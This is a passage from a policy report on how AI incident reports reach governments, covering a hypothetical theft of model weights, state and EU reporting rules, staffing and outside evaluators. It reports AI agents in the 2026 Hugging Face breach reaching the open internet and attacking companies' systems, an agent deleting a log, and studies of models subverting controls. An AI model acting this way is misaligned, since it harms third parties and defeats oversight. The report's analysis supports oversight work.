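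Enforcement would remain politically difficult even with a larger staff. Soares reports that when Brussels announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different digital law in the summer of 2026, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". Most of the large developers that the Office supervises are American. Its staff may be able to show that a company hid an incident, but the Commission would still have to decide whether punishing the company was worth a trade dispute.

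Christoph compares the AI Act with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission's record under that law gives some idea of how it might enforce the AI Act. Within months of gaining its powers, it opened proceedings against X, and later against TikTok and Meta. None of these cases led to a fine in the first year, but he thinks they persuaded other platforms to take the rules more seriously. However, the team that handled them was larger than the AI Office's and had years of experience in competition cases. It also dealt with services that anyone in Europe could open and inspect, while the AI Office may have to investigate a model that has never left its developer's servers.

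## One developer, several governments

Someone can also steal a model from its developer's servers. Officials in Sacramento, New York, Washington, London and Brussels might all want to know about the theft, but only some have a legal right to a notice, and the laws set different deadlines.

### A theft with injuries

In an invented case, a large developer in San Francisco confirms at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027 that an outsider copied the weights of its best model in February. It also learns that a criminal gang has used the copy to break into the control system of a refrigerated warehouse near Fresno, where an ammonia leak injured twelve workers. The gang is threatening to attack another warehouse that week. The company sells the model in New York and Europe and has signed the EU's Code of Practice.

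| Who hears | Latest time | What the company has to send | If nobody had been hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police or another public safety authority | 9 a.m., Tuesday 2 March | A disclosure of the incident, in no set form | No duty |
| DFS office (New York) | 9 a.m., Thursday 4 March | The four-item form | No duty |
| EU AI Office | Saturday 6 March | A first report under the Code, with updates to follow | The same report |
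| Cal OES (California) | Tuesday 16 March | The four-item form | No duty |
| CAISI, the NSA and CISA (Washington) | None | Whatever the company chooses | Voluntary |
| UK AISI and the NCSC (London) | None | Whatever the company chooses | Voluntary |

California and New York both let a company make the urgent disclosure to any suitable authority with jurisdiction, so one call to the FBI would probably satisfy both states. That call would be the only compulsory notice to reach a federal agency, but the company could notify a local police department instead.

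Cal OES, the office in the developer's own state, is notified last, ten days after Brussels. SB 53's wording leaves open whether the urgent call replaces the ordinary report. If it does, Cal OES might never receive the form. The company would also have to work out what Illinois's new law requires of it.

Nobody in Europe has been hurt, but Article 55 of the AI Act does not limit the reporting duty to harm inside the EU. The gang could also use the model just as easily against a warehouse in Rotterdam. The European report takes the most work. If the company files on 6 March, it must send its first update by 3 April, while neither California nor New York requires a second report.

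### The same theft with nobody hurt

If the warehouse's alarm had worked and everyone had escaped unhurt, the developer would not have to report the theft to California or New York, because both states count a theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury.

The 24-hour duty no longer applies either, even though the gang is still threatening an attack. That duty applies when "a critical safety incident" poses an imminent danger, and the theft is not such an incident until someone is injured. The company therefore has to warn the authorities about an attack only if an earlier one has already injured someone.

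The European report is still due on 6 March, because the Code gives the theft of model weights as an example of a serious cybersecurity breach. The Act defines a serious incident more narrowly. According to *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026), the definition covers death, critical infrastructure, fundamental rights and serious harm to property. A developer that had not signed the Code could argue that theft alone fits none of these categories.

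Hennis also points out that the Code mentions "near misses" three times, though the Act never uses the term. Signatories have to consider near misses when they look for systemic risks, and if one is serious enough, they may have to reassess their safety framework or update a model report. The AI Office might therefore find signs of a near miss in a revised document even when no incident report was due.

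The European duty may not apply if the company had never released the stolen model, because the Act exempts research and testing. MLex (2026) reported in September that lawmakers and legal experts were debating whether to update the law for models still in testing. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but it is unclear how it applies when a model escapes a supposedly sealed test, and the theft of a research model would raise a similar doubt. On the narrowest reading, a company could have its most powerful model stolen and have no duty to tell any of the offices in the table.

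Another part of California's law, SB 53, would still apply. It requires a large developer's published framework to cover how the developer protects unreleased weights. If the company had broken its framework, the Attorney General could bring a case later, but this requirement would not give anyone a warning in March. In practice the company would probably call the FBI, since it is the victim of a crime and wants its model back.

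### How recipients can share what they know

Both state laws allow for the possibility that a federal agency will collect these reports. Cal OES may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose standards for incident reporting are substantially equivalent to California's, or stricter. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard instead, and it violates SB 53 if it fails to do so. Cal OES must withdraw the designation if the federal standard no longer meets the requirement for equivalence.

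Under New York's version, as described by the insurance publisher IRMI, a developer that chooses the federal route must send the DFS office a copy of each incident report at the same time as it reports to the federal authorities. California does not require copies. If a federal system were created and developers opted into it, Cal OES could stop receiving reports altogether and would depend on the federal government to share them.

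There was no obvious federal standard to designate at the end of 2026, since the framework under the June order is voluntary and contains no duty to disclose incidents. But the clauses accept a "guidance document", so CAISI could in principle supply one without waiting for Congress. The guidance would be voluntary under federal law, but California could penalise a large developer that had opted in and then ignored it. The clauses do not cover foreign law or the laws of other states, so a full report to the EU does not excuse the company from filing in California.

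The states can also forward what they receive. Cal OES may send incident reports to the federal government, but the clause allowing this does not mention the risk summaries on internal use. A two-person team would most need help interpreting these summaries, and Cal OES has no express power to show them to CAISI. New York's office may share both incident reports and risk summaries with other governmental entities, and whatever it shares stays exempt from the state's public records law. Cal OES has not published even a count of the reports it has received, so nobody outside it can tell whether it has ever forwarded one.

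European rules are stricter. Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission and national authorities to protect the confidential information they obtain, including trade secrets. They may exchange it with regulators outside the EU only under an arrangement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. Britain left the EU in 2020, so the AI Office could not forward our developer's report to UK AISI without such an arrangement. None covering AI incident reports appears to be public.

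The American and British institutes have a closer connection. Under a 2024 memorandum, as Transformer describes it, they share research and model testing. They used it in late 2024 to jointly test Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. MLex's *OpenAI and Anthropic vulnerabilities found by US, UK safety institutes* (2025) reports that both companies later disclosed weaknesses the two institutes had found. Despite the memorandum, the White House asked developers in September 2026 to withhold new models from UK AISI, and there is no public example of either institute using the memorandum to pass on an incident report.

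The international network of AI institutes began in November 2024 with ten members, including the United States, Britain and the EU. Its members have tested models together, including AI agents working in several languages. This joint testing helps them agree on methods, which makes a British result more useful to an official in Brussels, but it does not oblige any member to tell the others about a stolen model.

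### What governments heard about the Hugging Face attack

Hugging Face seems to have been the first to tell the authorities about the July 2026 attack. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement by 16 July, before anyone had told it whose agents were responsible. An OpenAI spokesperson later told Bloomberg, according to KQED, that OpenAI had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities.

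The statement does not identify any of them, so it leaves open whether CAISI, the NSA or UK AISI heard from OpenAI before the public did and, if so, what the company told them. OpenAI already worked with both CAISI and UK AISI and could have informed them by phone.

The European Commission was more forthcoming. One of its officials told reporters on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had each told the Commission about their incidents before these became public, according to *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies* (2026), a TechTimes article that cites Reuters. OpenAI announced its incident on 21 July, so on this account the Commission knew about it by then, nearly two weeks before it could enforce the rules.

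That was still after OpenAI's own staff had seen warning signs. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, which summarises the company's technical report, an internal team saw in late May that models were reaching the open internet. A monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June, and the staff on call decided that the test could continue.

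Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead on AI, had a different complaint in The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*: "We learned of it from a corporate blog." Both accounts can be true if the Commission kept the notice to itself, since a confidential notice can work as intended and still leave legislators believing that nobody in government knew. Soares reports that the Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms, called Europe's response "silence".

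Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to tell anyone about the attack. Brussels received a notice that the company may not have owed. Herbosch and Bastians (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, disagree with Küsters and argue that the attack was reportable under the AI Act, but that future incidents may not be. In California, Cal OES told legislators that no notice was due, and LawAI, a research institute, doubts that the attack met every part of SB 53's deception clause.

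In September independent researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software packages, in May. A European Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report (Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). OpenAI said the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks, and that it could not confirm the claim that they had tried to exploit security flaws.

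The same article says that OpenAI did not report the hijacked German wiki either. That conflicts with the confirmation by Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier, which The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) also carried. A named spokesman is the better evidence, but two news outlets covering the same institution still disagreed about whether a report existed.

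The Commission could at least follow up with formal requests for information. According to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), it asked companies, among other things, whether they run their models in environments the models cannot break out of. American states had to use general legal powers to get similar material. Fifteen of them told OpenAI to preserve its documents, and the attorneys general of Alabama and California sent subpoenas.

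### One recipient or several

The theft in March shows why a developer might prefer a single recipient. Its security staff would be trying to stop a second attack while its lawyers compared definitions and filled in forms for New York, Brussels and Sacramento. A good European report contains most of the information required on the two American forms, so copying it across is quick. The bigger problem is deciding beforehand whether each law applies, which lawyers can dispute at length, as the Hugging Face attack shows.

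The number of recipients has also grown quickly. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counted only two jurisdictions, China and the EU, that required incident reporting for general-purpose AI as of July 2025. Three American states have since passed their own laws. The paper also notes that researchers have proposed different and even conflicting designs for reporting systems, and that nobody had comprehensively compared when each is appropriate.

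There are too few specialists to staff all of these offices well, so if each examined the same stolen model separately, most would do it badly.

But US policymakers have not agreed on who the single recipient should be. On 14 July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led, industry-funded organisation to test frontier models before release. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) reports that the White House was considering several proposals. A draft bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, the Great American AI Act, would instead give CAISI $100 million and have it license the auditors who check developers. A third proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut a model down. All three mainly concern testing, auditing or shutdown. An industry-funded body would also be an awkward place to report that one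 of its funders had hidden an incident.

The argument for several recipients is that one government may be unwilling or unable to act. In 2026, the White House sidelined CAISI, and Cal OES decided that the Hugging Face attack did not meet its threshold, while the AI Office pursued the same attack for months. If all notices had gone to one American office and that office had decided not to act, regulators would probably have taken the matter no further.

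A second recipient is useful as a fallback only if it can do something that the first will not. An office with two staff and no right to ask questions adds little except another place where the notice could leak. The EU is a real alternative because it can compel answers, although it may become less willing to do so if Washington threatens it over trade. UK AISI is also an alternative because it can work out what happened, but it cannot make a company cooperate.

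Governments could combine the two positions by agreeing on one form and one definition and letting the best-equipped office lead the technical work, while the others keep a legal right to a copy of each notice. New York's equivalence clause already does this on a small scale. It removes duplicate work but leaves the state enough information to object if the federal government does nothing.

### Federal preemption

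Congress could settle part of the dispute by preemption, passing a federal law that overrides state laws on the same subject. It had not done so for frontier AI by early December 2026. Most Democrats thought the preemption clause in Obernolte and Trahan's draft was too broad, and Transformer wrote that this left the bill almost no chance of passing in that Congress. The president's task force can challenge state laws in court, but it cannot repeal them.

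OpenAI favours what it calls "reverse federalism", in which states pass compatible laws while Congress debates, and the shared protections eventually become the national standard. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the company wants SB 53 to cover models still in training or evaluation. OpenAI also wants developers to watch for model conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. That wording fits the Hugging Face attack well, but because it describes a model's conduct, it would not obviously cover a person who stole the weights without hurting anyone.

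Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, expects a national law in early 2027, when the new Congress arrives, and wants it to include mandatory safety standards. Democrats will control both houses. Transformer's November article "What the blue tsunami means for AI policy" said strong legislation had become much more likely, though President Trump would still have to sign it. Miles Brundage, who used to run policy research at OpenAI, is less impressed by the industry's new support for regulation, because less than a year earlier some of the companies now asking for it were trying to overturn most state AI laws.

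The effect of preemption on our developer would depend on what Congress put in place of the state laws. If Congress overrode them and created no federal duty, the company would owe no report to the DFS office or Cal OES after the Fresno attack, and officials in Brussels would have a right to know about it that American officials lacked. If Congress copied SB 53's definitions into federal law, the gap over thefts without injuries would become national. A federal law with a broader definition and a capable recipient would improve on all three state laws, particularly if it kept New York's rule on copies.

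### Developers in China and elsewhere

SB 53 defines a frontier developer by what it trains and does not mention where it is based. Under that definition, a Chinese company that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations could have to report incidents to Cal OES, but California would find it hard to investigate or fine a company with no staff or assets in the state. No Chinese developer is known to have sent a notice to any of the American, British or European offices.

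The EU has gone furthest in trying. Borak reported that in August it sent requests for information to companies in Asia as well as in the United States and Europe. A company that wants to sell in Europe has a reason to answer, but one that only publishes its weights for anyone to download has much less to lose by not answering.

Open weights also change what there is to report. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, an open-weight model that developers ranked above GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 on a coding leaderboard. If the gang in Fresno had downloaded a model like this instead of stealing one, the same twelve workers would be in hospital, but nobody would have gained unauthorised access to any weights. The harm would also be far too small to count as a catastrophic risk under SB 53, so California's definition would not obviously cover the attack. The EU's might, because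 the attack harmed people's health, but the developer would first have to find out that somebody had used its model, and it would have no logs from the gang's computers.

China has its own compulsory reporting, so its government may learn of incidents that other governments do not. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios's "U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions". The channel could carry a warning that a Chinese developer would never send directly to California or the EU, but only if the Chinese government decided to share it. Neither government is known to have used the channel yet.

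## Recipients without technical staff, and ways to supply the expertise

A government can use a warning only if someone there understands it. Cal OES and New York's new office have a legal right to receive notices but very few people who could understand a technical one. An office without specialists can try to hire them or get their help in some other way, but both are difficult.

### Why specialists are hard to hire

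In 2025, the maximum salary on the ordinary federal pay scale was $195,200 for staff in Washington. IFP used that figure as the typical salary for a technical employee at CAISI, and concluded that senior researchers and team leaders would have to earn more for the center to compete with industry. Unlike government offices, AI companies can also pay people in shares.

At IFP's full cost of about $350,000 a year per specialist, the $618,000 proposed for Cal OES's work on SB 53 would pay for about 1.75 specialists, with nothing left to run the reporting portal.

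UK AISI has recruited excellent people even though it pays less than companies do. It can give them early access to unreleased models and the attention of ministers, which may make up for some of the difference. Its budget also helps. IFP calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year on CAISI to match the share of government spending that Britain gives its institute.

Hiring is slow as well. The EU AI Office's search for a lead scientific adviser ran for 20 months after applications closed, and New York announced its first full-time hire almost six months after the final RAISE Act was signed. A good candidate with an offer from a company is unlikely to wait that long.

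Some posts also require a security clearance, which can add months to hiring. The United States generally grants clearances only to its own citizens, which rules out many AI researchers. Even a highly skilled recruit to a state office might therefore be unable to see the federal government's classified tests of cyber ability.

The people who best understand frontier models have often worked for the companies that build them. They may own shares in a former employer or hope to go back, and even cutting those ties may not be enough, as Collin Burns's four days at CAISI showed. Strict rules against moving between government and AI companies would reduce these conflicts of interest but also deter recruits who expect to return to industry.

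California's legislators faced the same problem when they wrote rules for private auditors in AB 1405. An earlier draft would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. Under the enacted text, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the ban lasts only while the person is taking part in the audit, so an auditor could apply for a job at the company within days of finishing.

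### Special hiring authority

A government can exempt specialist posts from its normal pay and hiring rules. IFP points to two existing federal routes, either of which would let CAISI pay above the ordinary ceiling. One is NIST's authority to create senior scientific posts, and the other is the "excepted service", a class of federal jobs outside the usual competitive process.

An agency that is allowed to pay more still needs the money to do so. The AI Security and Innovation Act would raise CAISI's funding from its current $15 million to $20 million, enough for about 14 more specialists at IFP's rate. According to Transformer, lawmakers wanted a much larger increase, but a procedural rule bars such bills from exceeding a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee. The federal exemptions also don't help Cal OES or the New York office, which hire under state rules.

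### Charging the developers

Fees on developers can pay for technical staff, and they need not be large. New York will charge large developers for the cost of running the RAISE Act. Ten specialists at $350,000 each would cost $3.5 million a year, or about $583,000 per developer if six developers split the cost equally. That is a little over 0.1% of the minimum revenue for a developer to count as "large".

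A compulsory fee gives a company little influence, as long as the company cannot withhold payment when it dislikes a finding. A voluntary contribution is riskier. The EPIC Act, a bill in Congress, would set up a foundation through which companies and philanthropies could support NIST's work, including fellowships for specialists. IFP favours the bill, which might well bring good people into CAISI. But a developer whose models CAISI had tested could then choose whether to renew its gift.

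Fee income doesn't always reach the office that needs it. AB 1405 creates a fund for auditors' registration fees, but the state can spend the money only when the legislature appropriates it. Even an office with plenty of fee income would face slow recruitment and a shortage of candidates.

### Borrowing staff from a better-equipped body

Federal agencies can lend each other staff, and the Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets them exchange staff temporarily with state governments and universities. The Economy Act lets one federal agency buy work from another, so an agency worried about a model could pay CAISI to test it. IFP treats these arrangements as stopgaps. Borrowing staff can cost an agency very little, because the lending agency may keep paying their salaries.

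CAISI could in theory lend Cal OES a specialist for six months. That person could read risk summaries, teach its staff which questions to ask and call former colleagues about a difficult report. But CAISI is short of staff, and it belongs to an administration that has set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It could recall the specialist at any time, quite possibly during an emergency, when Cal OES would need one most.

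Help from abroad is no more secure. The White House asked developers to keep new models from UK AISI despite the memorandum between the US and UK institutes, which shows how quickly the priorities of a government that offers help can change. A university is less exposed to such political shifts, which is one advantage of New York's plan to use the new center at Binghamton.

### Standing panels

A panel lets an office consult people who would never take a government job. The EU's scientific panel has 60 members, while California used a group of four to prepare its November recommendations. According to the Governor of California, the members were Alondra Nelson, the law professor Gillian Hadfield, the philosopher Rob Reich and Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer. They and the state agencies finished in two months.

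An earlier version of California's SB 813 would have created a permanent seven-member commission to write standards for AI auditing. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a July hearing, *SB 813* (2026), quotes the California Chamber of Commerce's objection that no seven people could know enough about every field from healthcare to cybersecurity. The enacted law replaces the commission with working groups that will advise the state and must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

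Panels are good at writing standards and reviewing methods but poorly suited to giving urgent help, because their members have other jobs and may not have permission to see a confidential report. With so few experts available, some members will also have worked for a developer or want to. Such ties are found across the field. The Carnegie report on implementing SB 53, by Singer, Ziosi and others, had a contributor from Transluce, a nonprofit that has since begun assessing OpenAI from inside the company.

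### Licensed private verifiers in California

Private auditors could do the checking that an office can't do itself, much as accountants check a company's finances. On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws to build such a profession. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported both, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, warned that California was creating its own auditing regime before national and international standards had settled.

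AB 1405 regulates anyone who audits whether an AI system's internal controls comply with state law. The state's Government Operations Agency must open a register of auditors by 1 January 2029, and from that date unregistered people may not do such audits. Registered auditors must keep their evidence for ten years. They may not audit their own work or assign anyone who had a material role at the company in the matter under audit in the previous 12 months. Anyone can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the register.

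SB 813 adds a higher tier, the "independent verification organisation", for auditors who have shown that they can assess the risks of AI models. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the same agency until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria. The agency must consider whether an applicant has enough technical experts and is independent of the companies it assesses. Newsom has since ordered it to speed up work on both laws.

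Neither SB 813 nor AB 1405 gives Cal OES much help with a notice. SB 813 does not require a developer to hire a verifier. If one does, the verifier's annual report to the agency and the legislature covers its methods, funding and governance, but not what it found at any company. Under AB 1405, the audit report goes to the audited company. The report must describe any important gaps in the auditor's access to evidence, which a state official would want to know about, but the law does not provide for the official to receive a copy.

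Under an earlier draft of SB 813, included in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a developer whose model had been certified by an approved private body would have been presumed to have taken reasonable care if sued over injuries or property damage. This would have given companies a strong reason to look for a lenient certifier. The final law makes an audit relevant evidence in such a case but not conclusive.

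The laws make more sense as preparation for mandatory audits. Trade associations had argued that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent", with no settled procedures or professional rules, and the committee concluded that this was the main obstacle to requiring audits. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex (2026) that the two laws were a first step and that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit". California already requires outside audits in one area. A law signed the same week makes companies that run companion chatbots submit to independent child safety audits (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*). The state does not require outside audits of models that might help someone make a weapon.

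Illinois goes further. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill that became its frontier AI law gives auditors all the materials they reasonably need, and lets both the Attorney General and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security see the resulting reports. The emergency agency is a close counterpart of Cal OES. Its staff may be no better than Cal OES's at reading a reasoning trace, but they can read the report of an auditor who has examined the company.

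The draft Great American AI Act would do something similar nationally. Large developers would have to use a licensed verifier twice a year. CAISI would receive the results and could refer problems to the Attorney General. Transformer points out that companies would not have to follow their verifiers' recommendations.

### Evaluators inside the companies

An annual audit may miss an incident that lasts only a few hours. In the autumn of 2026, two developers began letting outside evaluators work inside their companies. In "An update on independent evaluators", published in October, Anthropic announced that six METR staff had access much like that of its own employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

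OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November, with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo studies whether models scheme against their developers, and Goodfire studies what happens inside a model as it works. The terms include a secure workspace on OpenAI's premises, a way to settle disputes, disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

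| Evaluator | What it can examine | What it can publish | What the company can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with access like that of employees | Its own reports | Require narrow redactions, with no veto |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, looking at training, testing and internal use within agreed limits | Public reports, and an account of the limits on its work | Redact confidential information and ask for a delay |
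| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own tests of alignment, for six weeks | Its independent assessment | The same |
| METR and Goodfire at OpenAI | Subjects within an agreed scope | Independent findings | The same |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes work closely related to the imaginary deleted log. Apollo's team will study whether training rewards models for subverting their controls, whether models do so during internal use, and whether anyone reading their reasoning would notice. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* covers how well OpenAI's own tests catch deception and manipulation. Knowing this would help an official decide how much weight to give clean results from the company.

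Sam Altman pledged employee-level access in September, after Anthropic did, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found OpenAI's pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the pledge is unmet, but welcomes the programme because the partners are credible and nobody forced OpenAI to invite them. Both points seem fair, since a four-month study of subversion is worth having even though it covers only what OpenAI agreed to show.

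METR's earlier work shows what an outsider can do with partial access. In May, METR published a review of the section of an Anthropic risk report on the danger of models automating AI research. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the evidence METR had, including five passages missing from the public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tried to mark each conclusion that relied on private evidence. METR (2026) also promised to publish another review if Anthropic's final changes affected METR's opinions.

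METR had tried a wider exercise in February and March with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR said in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that, except where it noted otherwise, the redactions had removed nothing important to its conclusions. Officials who cannot see the redacted text can at least learn whether it matters from someone who has seen it.

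No government body appears to have a right to receive these evaluators' findings directly. Officials can read the published reports, but those may arrive late. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. That delay is sensible when publication would help an attacker, but assessors could still send CAISI a confidential copy on the first day. This would give officials some warning and still leave the company time for repairs.

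Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Bank examiners, however, work for and report to the regulator, while a METR evaluator who found that an agent had deleted a log would presumably tell Anthropic first. The evaluator could use Cal OES's public reporting portal only if the confidentiality terms allowed it, and SB 53's whistleblower protection may not cover someone the developer does not employ.

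This kind of help is also too expensive for a small office. Assessing part of one company with six people over four months takes the equivalent of two years of one specialist's time, which costs about $700,000 at IFP's rate. That is more than the annual budget proposed for all of Cal OES's work on SB 53.

### Whether borrowed expertise leaves an office dependent

An office that relies on outside experts may end up relying on the companies it is supposed to check. The developer may pay those experts, decide what they see and offer them better jobs. An official with no technical training could not easily tell if any of this had softened a report. This might be worse than having no expert at all, since an office that knows it cannot judge a notice will at least treat the company's account with caution.

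The usual reply is that government specialists also depend on the companies. UK AISI's large staff could not examine Mythos 5.1 without Anthropic's cooperation. METR's six evaluators at Anthropic, who work for neither the company nor a government, probably see more of Anthropic's daily work than any official does.

The reply is right about information. Moving every expert onto the public payroll would not produce any more logs. Only a legal power to demand records does that, and it works for borrowed experts as well as permanent staff, as the EU AI Office's right to appoint outside evaluators shows. But the reply does not address money or careers, because a private verifier who annoys a developer may lose a client, while a civil servant keeps their salary.

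Some of the existing and proposed safeguards deal with these problems much better than others.

| Safeguard | Where it exists | Does it meet the objection? |
|---|---|---|
| Power to demand a company's records | EU AI Act | Yes, for information |
| Findings go to a government body | Illinois; the draft federal act | Yes, for the company's control over who learns of them |
| Money comes from a common pool, and the office chooses the expert | Anthropic has proposed pooled funding; New York charges developers but hires its own staff | Largely, for money |
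| Public account of what the evaluator could not see | Apollo Research's terms | Partly; the dependence remains, but officials can allow for it |
| Payment does not depend on the result | SB 813 | Hardly; the verifier still wants to be hired again |
| No job-seeking during the audit | AB 1405 | No; the ban ends with the audit |
| Registration and disclosure of conflicts | AB 1405; OpenAI's terms | No; officials learn of a conflict that is still there |

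The limits on an evaluator's work deserve particular attention because even an excellent report may not mention them. If METR and Redwood Research had not disclosed that their Hugging Face investigation left out OpenAI's safeguards and response, an official might have assumed that they approved of both.

Even with good safeguards, an office needs at least one specialist of its own to choose the outside expert, decide what to ask and notice when a question hasn't been answered. Cal OES could reasonably keep its small staff and call in evaluators when a report seemed serious, paying them from a charge on developers. Two specialists working on a report for six weeks would cost about $81,000 at IFP's rate, close to the top of the O'Brien estimate for handling a report. The legislature would have to approve the charge and give the evaluators a right to see the developer's records, because otherwise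 the developer could refuse.
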